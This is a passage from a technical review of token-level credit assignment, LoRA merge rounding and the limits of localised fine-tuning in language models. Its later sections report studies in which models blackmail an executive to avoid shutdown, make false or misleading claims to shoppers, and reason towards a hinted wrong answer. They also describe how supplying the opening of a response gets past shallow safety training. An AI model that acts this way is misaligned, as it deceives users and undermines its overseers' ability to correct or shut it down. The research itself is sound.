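The penalty is zero when the averages match and grows as they differ in either direction. Because $R$ is an average, a rise of 0.1 on half the tokens and a fall of 0.1 on the other half would leave the penalty at zero. Sandha and colleagues chose this form because small numerical differences made a per-token penalty noisy. The penalty stayed below 0.5 per cent of the total loss, and they attribute the stable reasoning mainly to the small update and the absence of a supervised loss on reasoning tokens.

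Training used LoRA and made one pass through the data. The first three tests below measure agentic coding, and the rest measure other abilities.

| Test | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 60.7 | 69.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| DeepSWE (long engineering tasks) | 24.7 | 27.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| IFBench (instruction-following) | 70.9 | 72.0 |
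| AA-LCR (long documents) | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| V* (vision) | 85.6 | 85.2 |

The Terminal-Bench gain of 8.4 points is probably too high. It uses NVIDIA's reported score of 60.7 as the baseline, but Sandha and colleagues measured 63.3 with their own set-up, which reduces the gain to 5.8. They also chose the released checkpoint partly because it did best on a subset of the same benchmark.

Retention was good in the main version, with no loss above 0.4 points. Its median reasoning per call on Terminal-Bench was 2,055 tokens, close to the original model's 2,144. A separately trained version, which stores many weights in 8 or 4 bits, also improved on agentic coding. Its overall score on LiveBench 2.0 rose from 46.5 to 50.3, but its research score fell by 3.1 points. None of the experiments trained on all tokens, however, so the retention may be due more to the small size of the update than to the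 selection of actions.

### How merging can erase a small update

Developers often add the trained LoRA matrices to the original weights and round the result to the model's storage format. This rounding can also erase the update. In the 16-bit format BF16, the next value above 1 is about 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 changes nothing after rounding.

In the main BF16 version of Nemotron, the median update was only 1.5 per cent of the gap between neighbouring values, and about 2.6 per cent of the adapted weights changed. Rounding removed 66 per cent of the update, measured by its overall size. Merging the same update into NVIDIA's lower-precision release removed 93 per cent and left the adapted 4-bit weights unchanged. Smaller updates lose a larger share. After five training steps, only 7 per cent of the update survived in BF16, compared with 34 per cent at the released checkpoint.

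Rounding also changes the update's direction, because a weight moves only if its change is large enough to round to a different stored value. The cosine similarity between the updates before and after rounding was 0.26, where 1 would mean the same direction.

Sandha and colleagues' remedy, merge-aware training, rounds the combined weights at every training step and calculates the loss with the rounded version. The gradient passes to the LoRA matrices as if rounding had not occurred, so small changes can accumulate until a stored weight changes. The method trains the part of the update that survives rounding to produce the desired behaviour, but does not increase the share that survives.

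Sandha and colleagues tested ordinary LoRA with the same data, objective and number of steps. After merging, both updates had kept 34 per cent of their size, but the merge-aware model scored 69.1 on Terminal-Bench and ordinary LoRA scored 63.5, almost the same as the original model's 63.3 in their set-up. The two runs also differed in how closely training reproduced the deployed model's numerical behaviour, so rounding the weights may not explain the whole gap. The researchers do not report the ordinary LoRA model's score before merging, which would show how much improvement the merge removed.

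Some of the ordinary update's effect remained after merging. On a set of difficult tasks, the merged model repeated failed steps in 38 per cent of its attempts, compared with 45 per cent for the original and 37 per cent for the merge-aware model. But it still declared failed tasks complete about as often as the original. Such a model could do well on a retention test because little of the intended change reached the stored weights, so developers need to measure both the new skill and the old ones after merging.

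## Token-level credit in group-based reinforcement learning

GRPO trains on responses that the model generates during training, so a developer can't edit them in advance to isolate a mistake. The developer can instead vary the advantage across each response's tokens. Basic GRPO gives every token the response's advantage $\hat{A}$. Token-level methods multiply $\hat{A}$ by a weight $w_t$ that varies with the position $t$, or add a bonus at some positions. They estimate which tokens mattered from the model's uncertainty, from new continuations of a response, or from comparisons with the model's correct solutions.

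### Credit from uncertainty

At most positions in a solution, grammar or an earlier step all but determines the next token. At a few, the model could take the solution in different directions. Entropy is one measure of this uncertainty:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ at that position. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* sets $w_t$ to 1 for the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy and to 0 for the rest. This takes little extra computation, because the trainer already has the probabilities. As noted earlier, the result matches or beats training on every token.

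Entropy can be high even when the model has a clear favourite. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.80 and 2,000 others share the remaining 0.20. The entropy is 2.0, compared with 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens, which is a much closer decision. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, therefore use the gap between the two most probable tokens, $M_t = p_1 - p_2$. Their method, MCPO, converts the gap into a score:

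$$h_t = \frac{0.9 - M_t}{0.6} \text{, limited to between 0 and 1}$$

A gap of 0.9 or more scores 0, and a gap of 0.3 or less scores 1. The token's advantage is then

$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A}\,\frac{4^{\,s h_t}}{\text{mean}\left(4^{\,s h_1}, \dots, 4^{\,s h_n}\right)}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, and $s$ is +1 if the response's advantage is positive and −1 if it is negative. Close decisions get more of the credit in a good response and less of the blame in a bad one.

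The example response has five tokens, "So we factor the left", and the model chose its most probable token each time. The last two columns show how MCPO divides an advantage of +0.9 and one of −0.9.

| Token | Probability | Gap $M$ | Score $h$ | Share of +0.9 | Share of −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.750 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| we | 0.940 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| factor | 0.600 | 0.30 | 1 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
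| the | 0.985 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| left | 0.970 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | | 4.5 | −4.5 |

Basic GRPO would give each token 0.9 or −0.9, with the same totals. MCPO moves credit towards "factor", where the model chose a method, and blame away from it.

### Why the total stays constant

Dividing by the mean keeps the total at 4.5. Without it, the positive total would be 8.1 and the negative total −3.4, so the method would push good responses 80 per cent harder and bad ones 25 per cent less. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, warn that weights of this kind can silently strengthen or weaken the checker's verdict on the whole response. Their method, TACE, also rescales its weights to average 1.

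A constant total also makes experiments easier to interpret. If the weights raised the total, a gain over GRPO could come from larger updates, which a developer could get more simply by raising the learning rate.

But the size of the update can still change when the total advantage is constant, because the gradient factor $1 - p$ varies between tokens. It is 0.40 for "factor" and only 0.015 for "the". MCPO's total update to the five chosen tokens' logits is 62 per cent larger than GRPO's in the good response and 42 per cent smaller in the bad one. MCPO still strengthens rewards relative to penalties because it favours the tokens with the largest gradients.

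MCPO needs no extra run of the model. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO on competition mathematics, training each model for 200 steps. MCPO raised the average score over six tests from 29.4 to 36.0 per cent for MiniCPM5-2B-Base and from 23.0 to 27.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base. It beat GRPO with all eight samples of training problems, five for MiniCPM5 and three for Qwen3.

The MCPO models also wrote answers more than twice as long, and runs that wrote longer answers scored higher. MCPO's largest gains were over two GRPO runs that averaged only 652 and 831 tokens per answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that uniform penalties discourage the model from starting new reasoning steps, while MCPO reduces the penalty where those steps begin. They did not test random scores in place of the gaps, so the gain does not show that the right tokens received the credit.

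### Credit from resampling

Reinforcement learning can also use the idea behind Pivotal Token Search, which is to compare how often the model succeeds before and after part of a response. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to agents that take many turns to finish a task. Testing every turn would be expensive, so their method, PROVER, tests one segment per group:

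1. A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini by default, compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and picks a segment of up to four turns that may explain the success.
2. The system restores the environment to its state just before the segment and has the agent finish the task eight times. It does the same from just after the segment.
3. The segment's estimated advantage is the difference between the two success rates, $\hat{\Delta} = \hat{V}_{\text{after}} - \hat{V}_{\text{before}}$.
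4. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is positive, PROVER adds it to the advantage of every token the agent wrote in the segment. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. PROVER does not divide by the standard deviation, so each success has an advantage of 0.75. If the agent then succeeds in two of eight continuations started before the segment and six of eight started after it, the tokens in the segment get an advantage of 1.25 and the other tokens keep 0.75.

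PROVER can therefore only raise the total, and chance differences add to it. If the true success rate is 50 per cent at both points, the estimated difference will still be positive about 40 per cent of the time, and the average bonus for this useless segment will be about 0.1.

Jung and colleagues trained two models on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and questions that require searching (SearchQA). The table gives the average score across the three tasks. SPO-chain also estimates credit by resampling, but at fixed boundaries.

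| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.07 | 60.12 |
| GRPO with extra attempts | 53.60 | 59.79 |
| SPO-chain | 50.45 | 60.55 |
| PROVER, random segments | – | 59.73 |
| PROVER | 59.43 | 64.40 |

Choosing segments at random gave no improvement over GRPO, which is good evidence that the judge's choice of segment mattered. GRPO also did not improve when given as many extra attempts as PROVER used. The reported error margins cover repeated evaluation of a trained model, not repeated training, and some of the variation in the results is hard to explain. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.4 with the larger GPT-5.4 as the judge, two points lower than with GPT-5.4-mini.

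PROVER generated between 2 and 17 per cent more tokens per step than GRPO in the 4-billion-parameter runs, and the judge cost 4 to 11 cents per step. Training time could increase by a larger percentage, as on SearchQA, where a step took 2.25 minutes instead of 1.39.

### Credit from the model's own solutions

If at least one response in a group is correct, the model can use it as a worked example without sampling anything more. Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, put a correct solution $y^{+}$ into the prompt and run the model again over the text of each response $y$. They then measure how much the example changes the model's predictions at each token:

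$$D_t = \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^{+}, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right), \qquad w_t = \frac{D_t}{D_t + c}$$

The constant $c$ is normally the 75th percentile of $D_t$ in the batch, so about three quarters of the tokens get a weight of one half or less. If $c$ is 0.01, a token with a divergence of 0.001 has a weight of 0.09, and one with a divergence of 0.1 has a weight of 0.91. The premise of SC-GRPO is that a prediction probably had little to do with the outcome if it stays the same when the model is given the solution.

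SC-GRPO uses these weights only when a group has at least two correct responses and at least one wrong one. If every response is wrong, it compares them with a randomly chosen response and gives a small advantage to those that differ most from it. It leaves GRPO unchanged for all other groups.

Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, coding and two kinds of agent task. Its average score over five tests was 39.4 with GRPO, 41.6 with DAPO and 47.4 with SC-GRPO. SC-GRPO's extra pass over each response lengthened a training step by 2 per cent in mathematics and 13 per cent in coding.

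Only part of this gain comes from redistributing credit. On the coding test, GRPO scored 39.6, and adding the weights in partly solved groups raised the score to 41.4. Adding a bonus for unusual responses in groups where every response failed raised it to 43.2, so the bonus accounts for half the gain. The weights also shrink the updates they apply to, because they are always below 1 and SC-GRPO doesn't rescale them. Groups with exactly one correct response keep their full weight, so the method shifts training towards harder problems as well as towards particular tokens.

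*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar signal in the opposite way. The model scores the same response under two extra prompts, one saying that the solution is correct and brilliant and the other that it is wrong and terrible. Of the tokens whose probability changed noticeably under both prompts, more than 91 per cent moved in the same direction both times. If these changes showed which tokens were good, most of them should have reversed between the two prompts. The affected tokens were often words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", while the probabilities of numbers and operators barely changed.

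Their method, CSCR, therefore gives sensitive tokens less credit. If $s_t$ is the larger of the two changes in log-probability, ignoring signs, the weight before rescaling is

$$w_t = 1 - 0.2\left(1 - e^{-10(s_t - 0.05)}\right)$$

when $s_t$ is at least 0.05, and 1 otherwise. CSCR then divides the weights by their mean, as MCPO does. Averaged over five mathematics tests, it raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B from 49.0 with GRPO to 53.7, and that of Qwen3-4B from 71.2 to 73.3.

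The two signals differ, because a full solution contains more information than a verdict, but He and colleagues report the same pattern when the extra prompts contained correct and incorrect solutions. They also found that slightly increasing the credit of sensitive tokens beat GRPO, though reducing it helped more. Since opposite weightings both helped, the gain may not depend on finding the decisive tokens. At most about a fifth of the tokens lose credit, and none loses more than 20 per cent. A gain of almost five points from such a small change needs confirmation in repeated training runs.

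### The same budget spent on ordinary GRPO

More accurate credit is not worth computing if ordinary training would improve the model more with the same amount of computation. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* with 1,668 training runs, and fixed the main comparisons before each study. A dense reward gives separate credit to intermediate steps. Their main example divides each response into six segments and samples four continuations from each of the five boundaries between them. A segment's credit is the change in success rate from its start to its end.

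If the cuts are evenly spaced, one continuation from each gives as much text as two and a half full responses. Four from each give as much as ten, so continuations make up about 91 per cent of all the text the model generates. A budget of 12.25 million tokens allowed 50 updates of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the dense reward. Plain GRPO allowed 584, keeping groups at eight responses and using the saved tokens for more updates with fresh responses.

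After the same number of updates, the dense reward was ahead by 1.5 percentage points on held-out mathematics problems, so it seems to have assigned credit better. The table gives its accuracy relative to GRPO at the same budget, averaged over 12 seeds.

| Continuations from each cut | Equal generated tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One | −6.8 | −2.2 |

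The gap is smaller at equal training time because the model generates continuations in large batches and never trains on them. Comparing methods by tokens alone therefore overstates how much time a dense reward takes. The time comparisons also end early, when the faster method runs out of tokens.

Singh and colleagues therefore ran another study in which four dense methods trained for the same length of time as a full GRPO run. They also raised the response length limit from 380 to 768 tokens. None of the four beat GRPO. The version with four continuations trailed by 3.3 points, and a version that also trained on its continuations trailed by 5.2. The version with one continuation trailed by 1.1, as did a method adapted from VinePPO, an earlier resampling method. The one-continuation result was uncertain enough that a small gain over GRPO remains possible, and that version caught up when given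 25 per cent more time.

Credit that needs no continuations fared better, but still did not beat GRPO in the same training time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple regression to predict success from the model's hidden vectors. At equal tokens, two ways of using its predictions changed accuracy by −0.4 and +0.7 points. Fitting the regression lengthened training by nearly a quarter, and at equal time both trailed GRPO by 1.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

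Using computation to choose better problems was more successful. Training on problems that the model had about an even chance of solving raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same number of tokens. But doubling GRPO's learning rate alone raised Qwen3-0.6B's score by 1.9 points. A gain of one or two points over an untuned baseline is therefore weak evidence for any new credit rule, especially one that changes the total advantage.

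The equal-budget experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters and mathematics problems with numerical answers. At the 380-token limit, 73 per cent of the initial responses were cut off, so the models were partly learning to finish within the limit. Singh and colleagues also adapted the published resampling methods to their own set-up without reproducing them in full. VinePPO's developers had reported that their method outperformed GRPO.

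The result is strongest as an objection to resampling throughout every response. PROVER avoids much of that computation by testing one segment, and its comparison with GRPO given extra attempts partly answers the criticism. But that comparison gave GRPO more attempts within the same 100 updates, whereas Singh and colleagues gave it more updates. On SearchQA, GRPO could have made about 160 updates in the time PROVER took to make 100.

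SC-GRPO and MCPO add little computation per response. However, Liu and colleagues matched the number of updates rather than the number of generated tokens. If MCPO's responses were longer than GRPO's by the same ratio in training as in testing, MCPO used more than twice as many tokens.

### Probability ratios over whole responses

GSPO, from Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team, instead uses one probability ratio for each whole response. They consider GRPO's token-level ratios too noisy. In their experience, this noise could make training collapse, and often training could not recover even when restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

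The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their groups of parameters, called experts, for each token. After one update to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 10 per cent of the experts active for the same response had changed. Token probabilities could then jump even though the probability of the whole response stayed fairly stable. GRPO needed a workaround that reused the old choice of experts to train stably, while GSPO trained stably without it.

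Zheng and colleagues conclude that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. This does not rule out token-level credit, because the ratio measures how much the model has changed since it wrote the sample, while the advantage measures how much the sample deserves reinforcement. Shen and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey, grouping ratios with the handling of samples and credit assignment with the reward.

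The difference is clearest at the first update on fresh samples. Every ratio is then 1, so GRPO and GSPO make the same update, but we still have to choose how to divide the advantage among tokens. In their main dense-reward comparison, Singh and colleagues made only one update per batch, so noisy ratios can't explain why resampling wasn't worthwhile there. At later updates, GRPO multiplies a token's gradient by $\rho_t \hat{A}$, where $\rho_t$ is the token's ratio. GSPO uses $s\hat{A}$, where $s$ is the whole response's ratio. The Qwen team's variant with token-level credit uses $s\hat{A}_t$.

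Token-level ratios can also approximate a whole-response correction. The exact correction is the product of the token ratios, and when they are all close to 1,

$$\rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_n \approx 1 + (\rho_1 - 1) + (\rho_2 - 1) + \dots + (\rho_n - 1)$$

Multiplying the right-hand side by the advantage gives the same gradient as GRPO's token terms, before clipping and division by length. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one, and it is accurate when the total change over the response is small. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. If each ratio is 1.002, the product is 7.4 and the approximation gives 3.0.

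The approximation therefore gets worse with long responses and with many updates on the same batch. It also gets worse when the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. GSPO's ratio is also inexact. Because it is a geometric mean, it would be 1.002 in the second case, while the exact correction is 7.4.

### Efficiency and retention

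The main experiments on MCPO, PROVER, SC-GRPO, TACE and CSCR all test models on the kinds of task they were trained on. MCPO and CSCR use mathematics, TACE uses visual reasoning, and PROVER uses its three training environments. SC-GRPO comes closest to an exception, because Shan and colleagues trained a model on one set of coding problems and tested it on another, from Codeforces. It scored 5 per cent higher than DAPO in relative terms, but both sets measure coding. None of these experiments tests whether a model trained for mathematics has become worse at following instructions or recalling facts. They therefore provide evidence that better credit assignment makes learning more efficient, but not that it helps a model retain its other abilities.

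Even closely related skills can suffer. TACE scored highest in its comparison on three visual reasoning tests, but on WeMath, a visual mathematics test, it scored 45.6 per cent, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model and 56.6 for GRPO. Chen and colleagues took the last two figures from another paper, so different test set-ups could explain some of the gap. TACE also changes how the advantage of the whole response is calculated, so its token weights may not be the cause of the lower score.

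In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues gave a dense reward five times the normal weight. Accuracy on the training task fell from 25 to 12 per cent, although the reward still pointed in almost the same direction as an independent estimate of the best update. The model's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as in runs with a low weight. A large divergence often accompanies forgetting, so even well-directed token credit could harm other abilities if it moves the model too far.

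## What a localised update cannot do

An update can be local in three senses. The loss may cover only some token positions, training may change only some parameters, or the model's behaviour may change only in the situations the developer intended. Developers choose the positions and parameters directly, but neither choice guarantees the local change in behaviour they want.

Results from earlier sections show that the three can differ widely. Phi-4's single-token pairs came almost entirely from questions with checkable answers, yet they also improved its chat. Training on company filings changed a tiny share of a model's parameters but severely damaged its routing. Conversely, training on Kim and colleagues' safest preference pairs updated every parameter on every token but barely reduced general capability.

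### How far one position reaches

The simplest case is an update to the output layer alone, which is how Paech and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B, with weaker suppression as a result. A step that lowers a token's logit subtracts $\eta h$ from the token's output vector, where $h$ is the hidden vector at the trained position and $\eta$ is the step size. In any other context, with hidden vector $h'$, the same token's logit then changes by

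$$\Delta z' = -\eta\, h \cdot h'$$

At the trained position, the token's logit changes by $-\eta\|h\|^2$. If the hidden vector in another context has the same length as $h$ and a cosine similarity of 0.4 with it, the logit there changes by 40 per cent as much, even though the loss didn't include that context. Most hidden vectors overlap in this way, so the token becomes slightly less likely in almost every context. When training also changes earlier layers, the hidden vectors change too, which makes the effect on other contexts harder to predict.

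A zero weight doesn't keep a token's probability fixed either, as Saini and colleagues point out about their mask. Raising the probability of "aspirin" at an unmasked position lowers the probability of "the" there, even if "the" is on the list of masked tokens.

Few studies measure this spread directly, and the tests of FTPO come closest. Paech and colleagues tested their models on 96 prompts from a different creative-writing set and found a similar pattern of suppression and quality, so the training carried over to new stories, as they intended. They also asked for a 500-word story that used a banned phrase exactly three times, and report that their methods still allowed banned phrases when the prompt required them. The correction therefore stayed narrow, at least for stock phrases and a very explicit request.

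### A safety correction limited to 50 tokens

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, offer broader evidence, with a different kind of restriction. Their loss covers every position in a response but only 50 entries in the vocabulary. They first build a teacher by adding a fixed "refusal direction" to a model's internal activity, which makes it decline every request, harmless ones included. They then find the 50 tokens that the teacher most consistently favours over the original model. Finally, the original model answers 100 harmful prompts, and training moves its probabilities for those tokens towards the teacher's:

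$$\mathcal{L}_t = \sum_{v \in S} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

where $S$ is the set of 50 tokens. As a control, they ran the same training with the sum over the whole vocabulary. Attack success in the table is the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded in seven safety tests. General capability averages five tests, and the last two columns average MATH and HumanEval.

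| Model | Attack success, before → after | General capability, before → after | Maths and coding, 50 tokens | Maths and coding, whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 → 0.91 | 71.68 → 71.39 | 59.03 | 58.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 → 1.48 | 68.90 → 69.17 | 53.76 | 52.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 → 4.06 | 63.61 → 62.86 | 44.92 | 41.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 → 3.54 | 63.64 → 63.18 | 45.49 | 43.18 |

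The restriction reduced the loss in mathematics and coding by 0.4 to 3.9 points. This is fairly good evidence for localisation, although imitating the teacher across the whole vocabulary may also have changed the models more. Llama-3-8B hardly became safer, so there was little change to contain. A two-dimensional plot of the models' hidden states on 300 general prompts showed almost no shift, but such a plot can miss a small one.

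The choice of tokens provided only part of the protection. When Li and colleagues kept the same tokens and positions but rescaled the 50 probabilities to add up to one before computing the loss, Llama-3.2-3B's general capability fell from 62.86 to 58.10. They attribute the fall to training that inflated the logits of the selected tokens and so made the other tokens less probable.

Even a narrow change may affect the wrong inputs. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that Tülu 3, an open model, had learned to reject true statements about inventions when their phrasing matched a style in its training data. Putting other text before the question reduced the fault but did not remove it. The developers did not restrict Tülu 3's training to selected positions, but the case shows that a learned correction can depend on the style of a statement rather than its subject.

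### Faults with no position to correct

Length cannot be traced to a single starting token the way a banned phrase can. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of stopping after each sentence, so its answers average 20 sentences. Doubling that chance after the first sentence alone reduces the average to 19. Halving the average requires doubling the chance after every sentence. The structure of an argument poses a similar problem. A circular proof can consist of true sentences, each plausible after the last, and the fault lies in how the opening assumption relates to the conclusion. In a long plan, each step may be sensible even though the steps are in the wrong order.

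Correcting individual tokens can address only some kinds of dishonesty. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied shopping assistants before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When one model knew that a product lacked a feature, the rate at which it claimed the product had it rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. A false claim of that kind has a token to correct, such as the "yes" in a reply about 5G. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, also increased, by 57.8 per cent, and it has no false token to correct. An assistant palters, for example, when it praises a fund's strong historical returns and leaves out its high risks.

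No token in that sentence is false. A developer could train the model to continue with "However" instead of stopping, but a warning could go in several places, and the word helps only if the model then discloses the risk. Raters also disagree about which responses have the fault. In the human studies by Liang and colleagues, agreement between individual raters was barely above chance, with a coefficient of 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. Their counts come from a judge model, which matched the majority of raters in 70 to 90 per cent of cases.

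Bias can also build up through a response without any single sentence standing out. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and had the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this, keeping one more sentence each time.

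The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more of the reasoning was kept, with no sudden jump at one sentence. Part of the bias lay in what the model left out. It wrote "Wait", which often marks a second look, 30 per cent less often when it was given the hint. A method that looks for bad tokens to penalise would find none where "Wait" was missing.

### The same fault in other words

Changing one token may only delay a fault. If the same fault can occur at five later points, with an independent probability of 30 per cent at each, it will return in 83 per cent of responses.

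Macar and colleagues saw removed ideas return in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They removed a sentence from the model's reasoning, let it continue, and checked whether a sentence with a similar meaning appeared later. If one did, they resampled from there, and they counted how many rounds it took to eliminate the idea. Planning sentences were hard to eliminate, and removing them completely had a large effect on the outcome. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail.

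The most alarming sentence in a model's reasoning can be the wrong target for a localised update. Training against "My survival takes precedence" might remove such statements from the reasoning without stopping the blackmail. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a related difficulty: at some points the context constrains the reasoning so strongly that a resampled sentence usually means much the same as the original.

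Banned words can also return in altered forms. Paech and colleagues cite a 2023 machine translation study by Jon and colleagues, in which models replaced banned words with slightly different spellings and related word forms. The pipeline built by Paech and colleagues can run extra rounds to catch overused phrases that emerge after the first set is removed, although the published settings for Gemma add no new phrases in later rounds. Liquid AI likewise found that removing some repetition loops could expose others.

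Most of this evidence comes from intervening while a model writes, not from training it. FTPO's suppression score can't show whether training removes a cliché or only leads the model to rephrase it, because the score counts only the listed patterns. A better test would be to train against the first token of a fault and then have judges look for the same fault in any wording.

### Safety training that fades after the opening

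Refusals seem easy to train with a localised update because they tend to start with a few familiar words. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of a response. An attacker who can write the opening of the answer may therefore get past the refusal, because training has changed little of the model's behaviour after that point.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this effect to gradients that concentrate on early positions and fade later in the response. This fits the factor $1-p$, because once a response has begun "I'm sorry, but", the rest of the refusal is predictable and adds little to the update. The paper reports that continuing training where the gradients had faded reduced successful attacks by 96 to 98 per cent.

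In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), average suppression at positions 20 to 100 of unsafe responses was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with training in stages. The models trained in stages also better resisted attacks that supplied the opening of the response. *SafeSteer*'s token selection shows the same contrast. The first token of the teacher's refusals gave words such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", but the list shifted towards "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful" when seven tokens were included.

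Even a whole-response loss such as DPO's can produce a shallow change, mostly in the opening of the response. Developers who deliberately limit safety training to the opening would risk building in the same weakness. There is a better case for protecting the few tokens where safety training has already worked. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) identifies the tokens on which a safe model differs most from its base model and constrains them during later fine-tuning.

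### Narrow training data

A model can pass the test a correction was built for while the rest of its behaviour changes little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved on those tests.

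| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 million | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas with reasoning, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate automated audits. Training on the advice data raised test scores as much with far fewer tokens, and gave the best overall result on an older version of the audit, even though the user, not the model, faces the dilemma in those conversations. This was partly because the advice data was broader, but also because Claude had rewritten the advice to follow the principles in Anthropic's constitution for it. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour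 rate was 19 per cent.

The narrow datasets in the table all consist of whole responses, and nobody compared training on them with training on selected tokens. These experiments therefore bear on localised updates only by analogy, as a warning that success on the targeted cases is weak evidence of success on others. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also reports that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. How far a correction generalises therefore depends partly on the model's earlier training.

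### The cost of choosing the wrong tokens

A localised update requires choosing which tokens to change, and a poor choice can do more harm than weighting all tokens equally. In one version of *SafeSteer*, Li and colleagues selected the 50 tokens from text the original model had written instead of from the teacher's refusals. For Llama-3-8B, the list filled with formatting tokens such as paragraph breaks. Training on them taught the model to insert blank lines instead of refusing, and attack success on one test rose from 1 to 75 per cent.

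Decisive tokens are rare, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag harmless ones. If a rejected response has 500 tokens and five are wrong, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the wrong tokens and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the rest will select about 4.5 wrong tokens and 25 correct ones. Wrong tokens then make up about 15 per cent of those penalised, compared with 1 per cent under a uniform penalty. But a mask never directly penalises an error that the detector misses, however long training lasts.

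Repetition can make a detector's mistakes worse. Uniform credit raises a harmless word's probability in good responses and lowers it in bad ones, so the effects roughly cancel over many responses. If a detector flags the word only when it appears in bad responses, the penalties accumulate.

Scores based on correlation make it easy to mistake a low-scoring token for a wrong one. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) learned an adjustment to token logits from whether answers were correct, and the adjustment suppressed 5,602 tokens. The paper cautions that these tokens are not wrong in themselves. Many just receive less support from correct answers than the tokens that state the answer.

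It is not even clear which unit of text to search for an error. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) notes that sentence boundaries do not reliably match steps of reasoning. In its method, the model marks the end of each thought as it writes, so that it can identify the faulty step and restart from the one before it. The marks identify a step rather than a token, and that step can contain both the error and the valid method that led up to it. Even if the right token is found, the correction may not last, because rounding during merging can erase a small update.
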